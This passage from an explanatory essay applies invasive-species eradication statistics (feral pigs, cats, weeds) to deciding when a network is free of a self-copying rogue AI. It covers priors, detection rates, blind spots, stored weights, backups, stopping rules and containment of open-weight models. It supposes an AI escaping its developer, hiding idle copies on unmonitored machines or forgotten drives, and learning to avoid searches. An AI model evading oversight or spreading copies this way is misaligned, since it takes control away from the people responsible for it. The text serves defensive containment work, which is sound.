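| Chance that one weekly search finds a copy | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
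|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 weeks | 44 weeks | 65 weeks |
| 30% | 7 weeks | 13 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 60% | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |

Ecologists can base a prior on past projects. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023), a review of these methods, cites a database of more than 1,550 eradication attempts on islands, of which 1,081 succeeded. A new project might therefore start by assuming roughly a 30% chance of failure. Nobody has such a record for rogue AI, so staff should check whether their conclusion still holds under a pessimistic prior.

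### Machines that no search reaches

The formula assumes that the searches are independent. But if a scanner can't detect a copy on a certain machine this week, it probably can't next week either. Suppose that, if a copy remains, there is a 2% chance that it is only in places no search covers, such as a server missing from the company's inventory. The chance that *n* searches all miss it is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.7^*n*.

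With an even prior, the probability that a copy remains is now 2.9% after 13 weeks instead of 0.96%. It never falls below about 2%, however long the staff continue. With a prior of 90%, it never falls below 15%.

Only a different kind of search can lower this floor. When the company Prohunt was removing feral pigs from Santa Cruz Island, off California, it planned to use an infrared camera mounted on a helicopter to confirm that none were left. *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (Macdonald and Walker, 2008) describes a test in which the camera could not detect pigs under the dense bushes where they often hid. Flying over the same bushes again would not have helped, so Prohunt decided not to use the camera.

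### Why the last copies are the hardest to find

Searches first find the copies that are easiest to detect. Suppose 100 copies are running and none of them replicates. Ninety are on well-monitored machines, where a weekly search has a 50% chance of finding each one. The other ten are on poorly monitored machines, where the chance is 5%.

At the start, a search has a 46% chance of finding the average copy. After four weeks, about 14 copies are left and the chance of finding the average one is 23%. After eight weeks, about seven are left, nearly all on the poorly monitored machines, and the chance is 7%. The ninth week's search then has a 60% chance of finding nothing.

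Staff who keep using a detection rate from early in the campaign will be much too confident that no copy is left. If they assume a 30% chance of finding a copy each week, but the last copy has only a 5% weekly chance of being found, then after 13 weeks without finding one, the probability that it is still there is 34%, not the 1% they would calculate.

Animals can also learn to avoid hunters. Prohunt set traps, then shot pigs from helicopters, and finally sent in hunters on foot, so that few pigs would survive an encounter and become wary. An AI might also learn from a search, but detection rates would fall even if it didn't.

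*Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests* (Ramsey and Will, 2012) warns that the total catch levels off in the same way whether no animals are left or the survivors have become impossible to catch. It recommends running a separate detection method alongside the main one throughout the campaign. Staff who search for a rogue AI mainly by scanning machines could also check network records for signs of copies.

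Finding nothing is strong evidence against a growing outbreak but weak evidence against a single inactive copy, because an outbreak becomes easier to notice as it spreads. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being found in a week, and staff initially think it equally likely that a copy survives or that none does. If the number of copies would double weekly, seven weeks of finding nothing bring the probability of a surviving copy below 1%. For a single copy that doesn't replicate, this would take 90 weeks.

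### Stored weights

Weeds also have an inactive form, seeds that can survive in the soil for years. Partly for this reason, *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) calls certainty that a species is gone "fanciful". *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, 2011) notes that many programmes have to continue for decades. In the simulations in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradicating an invasion* (2006), seed lifespan was among the strongest influences on how long eradication took.

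Model weights stored on a disk put no load on a GPU and send no traffic, so a search for activity can't find them, and *p* is zero. Staff have to search the disks instead and investigate every large file they can't explain, because an altered copy of the weights won't match a known hash.

A company is most likely to keep a copy by accident in its backups. If it backs up its servers every night, some backups will contain the copy, and restoring one could put the copy back on a clean machine. If the company deletes backups after 90 days, this risk ends 90 days after staff remove the last copy from its servers. But files on a disconnected drive aren't deleted on a schedule.

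An installed copy can also sit idle, as most Conficker infections did after the worm's creators lost contact with them.

### The pigs of Santa Cruz Island

Prohunt divided the island, about 246 square kilometres, into five fenced zones and began hunting in April 2005. It killed 5,036 pigs in all. It checked for survivors mainly by releasing pigs wearing radio collars into the cleared zones, at least one for every 1,000 acres. Pigs seek each other's company, so staff located each collared pig every third day and looked for uncollared ones nearby. They did this for five to 11 months in each zone.

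The collared pigs missed at least one surviving pig, which Prohunt caught with a net gun. That pig was in a zone that Prohunt had been forced to hunt in a hurry, and the company blames the rush.

*Quantifying eradication success* (Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison, 2009) used the hunting records to work out how detection depended on effort, and from that estimated the chance that others remained. The simplest version of this method needs only two weeks of equal effort. If hunters remove 60 animals in the first week and 30 in the second, each week probably removes about half of those present. The population therefore started at about 120, and about 30 are left.

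Once they knew how likely a given amount of searching was to find a pig, they could calculate how much more they would have to search without finding one before declaring success. The answer depended heavily on the prior unless searchers covered more than 30 kilometres per square kilometre from the air, or 38 on the ground. Searching the whole island from the air at 30 kilometres per square kilometre would take about 7,400 kilometres of flying.

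The analysts also mapped the places that collared pigs rarely visited and asked for extra searches there, covering 31% to 48% of each zone. Prohunt found this counterintuitive because these places were probably poor habitat for pigs, but it searched them anyway, along with the places where its hunters thought a pig was most likely to be hiding. Neither search found anything, nor did two low-level flights over the entire island in early 2007. Staff then walked every fence to check for gaps. The whole programme cost $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Island pig eradication completed*.

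A similar project on San Nicolas Island, also off California, tested the method on a small scale. Hunters had removed 57 feral cats by April 2010. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) estimated that one to four cats were left, most likely only the one a camera had already photographed, with a 25% chance of at least two. A second cat did turn up, and staff removed both in June.

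Security teams could use their own clean-up records in the same way, but only after they have stopped the spread, because the method assumes that no new animals are born between counts. It also tends to miss the targets that are hardest to find. In the example with 100 copies, using the method on the first two weeks of records gives an estimate of 92 copies at the start, which leaves out most of the ten on poorly monitored machines.

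Hiding harmless test installations would give a more direct measurement. If searchers find 20 out of 20, they can be 95% confident that they detect at least 86% of installations like those. The test can't measure their chance of finding a copy in a place where nobody thought to hide a test installation.

### When to stop looking

Many programmes to eradicate invasive species declare success after a set period without a sighting. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley report that two years is a popular rule for animals, and three to five years for weeds. These rules don't account for how hard anyone looked or how much harm a mistake would do.

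Another approach is to stop once the probability of absence passes a threshold, usually 95% or 99%. This rule is easy to explain, but the risk of a mistake grows when staff clear a network in parts. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that if ten zones each pass at exactly 95%, there is a 40% chance that at least one still has survivors. With 50 groups of machines, the chance would be 92%. To be 95% sure of all 50, staff would need to be 99.9% sure of each. The review therefore recommends continuing cheaper monitoring in cleared zones while the main team moves on.

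Regan and colleagues base the decision on costs instead, and stop when one more search would cost more than the harm it is expected to avert. In a simplified version, let *q* be the current probability that a copy remains, *C* the cost of one search and *H* the harm from missing a copy. The next search finds a copy with probability *qp*, so it is worth doing only if *qpH* is greater than *C*. Staff should stop when:

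*q* < *C*/(*pH*)

Suppose a weekly search costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a copy if one exists, and a missed copy would do $2 million of damage. Staff should stop searching once *q*, the probability that a copy remains, is below 3.3%. If *q* starts at 50%, that takes ten weekly searches that find nothing. If the damage would be $200 million, they should stop below 0.033%, which takes 23 weeks. Making the damage 100 times greater adds only 13 weeks because each unsuccessful search cuts *q* by about 30%.

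Wrongly declaring San Nicolas Island free of cats would have meant repeating the project, at a cost of $1.4 million. The cheapest plan overall was to search 75 kilometres for signs of cats and then stop. Staff searched 270 kilometres and logged 3,294 camera-nights, without finding any. Regan and colleagues found that the managers of a programme against the weed *Helenium amarum* were also cautious about when to stop.

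The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to estimate the numbers it uses. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, object that earlier work ignored uncertainty in these estimates. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, use the pattern of past sightings to avoid estimating the detection rate. Estimating the harm is harder to avoid. For invasive species, the harm includes lost biodiversity, which has no agreed price. For a rogue AI, it could range from a few stolen passwords to a new outbreak.

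The rule can also end a search while the risk is still high. If the only remaining risk is a 2% chance that a copy sits where the search cannot reach, repeating the search would not reduce that risk, however much harm the copy could do. Staff should stop that search but not declare the network clear. They could spend the money on a different method or keep the network disconnected for longer.

### When anyone can download the model

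Ramsey and Will list three conditions for eradicating an animal population. Every animal must be at risk of capture, hunters must remove animals faster than they breed, and no new ones may arrive. An island's coast helps keep new animals out. A company's network has no such barrier, and if the AI runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and release the AI again.

Nobody can certify that such a model's weights are gone everywhere, but a company can certify that no copy or installation remains on a stated list of machines on a stated date, with a stated probability of error. It can also certify containment, meaning that any copy that gets in would produce fewer than one further copy on average (R below 1).

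Containment of this kind can come close to eradication in practice. Suppose two copies a month get in from outside, and each copy runs for half a day and makes 0.5 others on average. Each arrival then leads to two copies in total, including itself, so there are four copies a month. Together they run for at most two days, so the company is free of running copies at least 93% of the time.

If staff find another copy after an all-clear, they need to know whether they missed it or it arrived later. Prohunt stored blood and tissue from about 250 pigs so that the island's managers could tell a survivor from a pig that someone had brought over. If the rogue AI runs on a public model, the weights would be the same in both cases. Staff should therefore keep the agent software, prompts, login keys and logs from the copies they remove, which may show where a later copy came from.

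If the weights were never public, as with a frontier model that escaped from its developer, it is possible in principle to delete every copy. But one copy on a forgotten drive would be enough for the AI to spread again, and nobody can search every drive in the world.

### Checking an all-clear

Anyone asked to accept an all-clear could put these questions to the team that issued it:

- Which machines does it cover, and how did the team check that the list was complete?
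- Does it cover stored weights, backups and stolen keys, or only running copies?
- What prior did the team use, and would a prior of 90% change the conclusion?
- Did the team measure its detection rate late in the campaign, on poorly monitored machines?
- Did at least two different methods find nothing, and could one copy have escaped both for the same reason?
- Has the team closed the routes the copies used, including passwords they may have stolen?
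- What is the chance that the whole network is clear, not just each part of it?
- Who will keep watching, and what discovery would cancel the all-clear?
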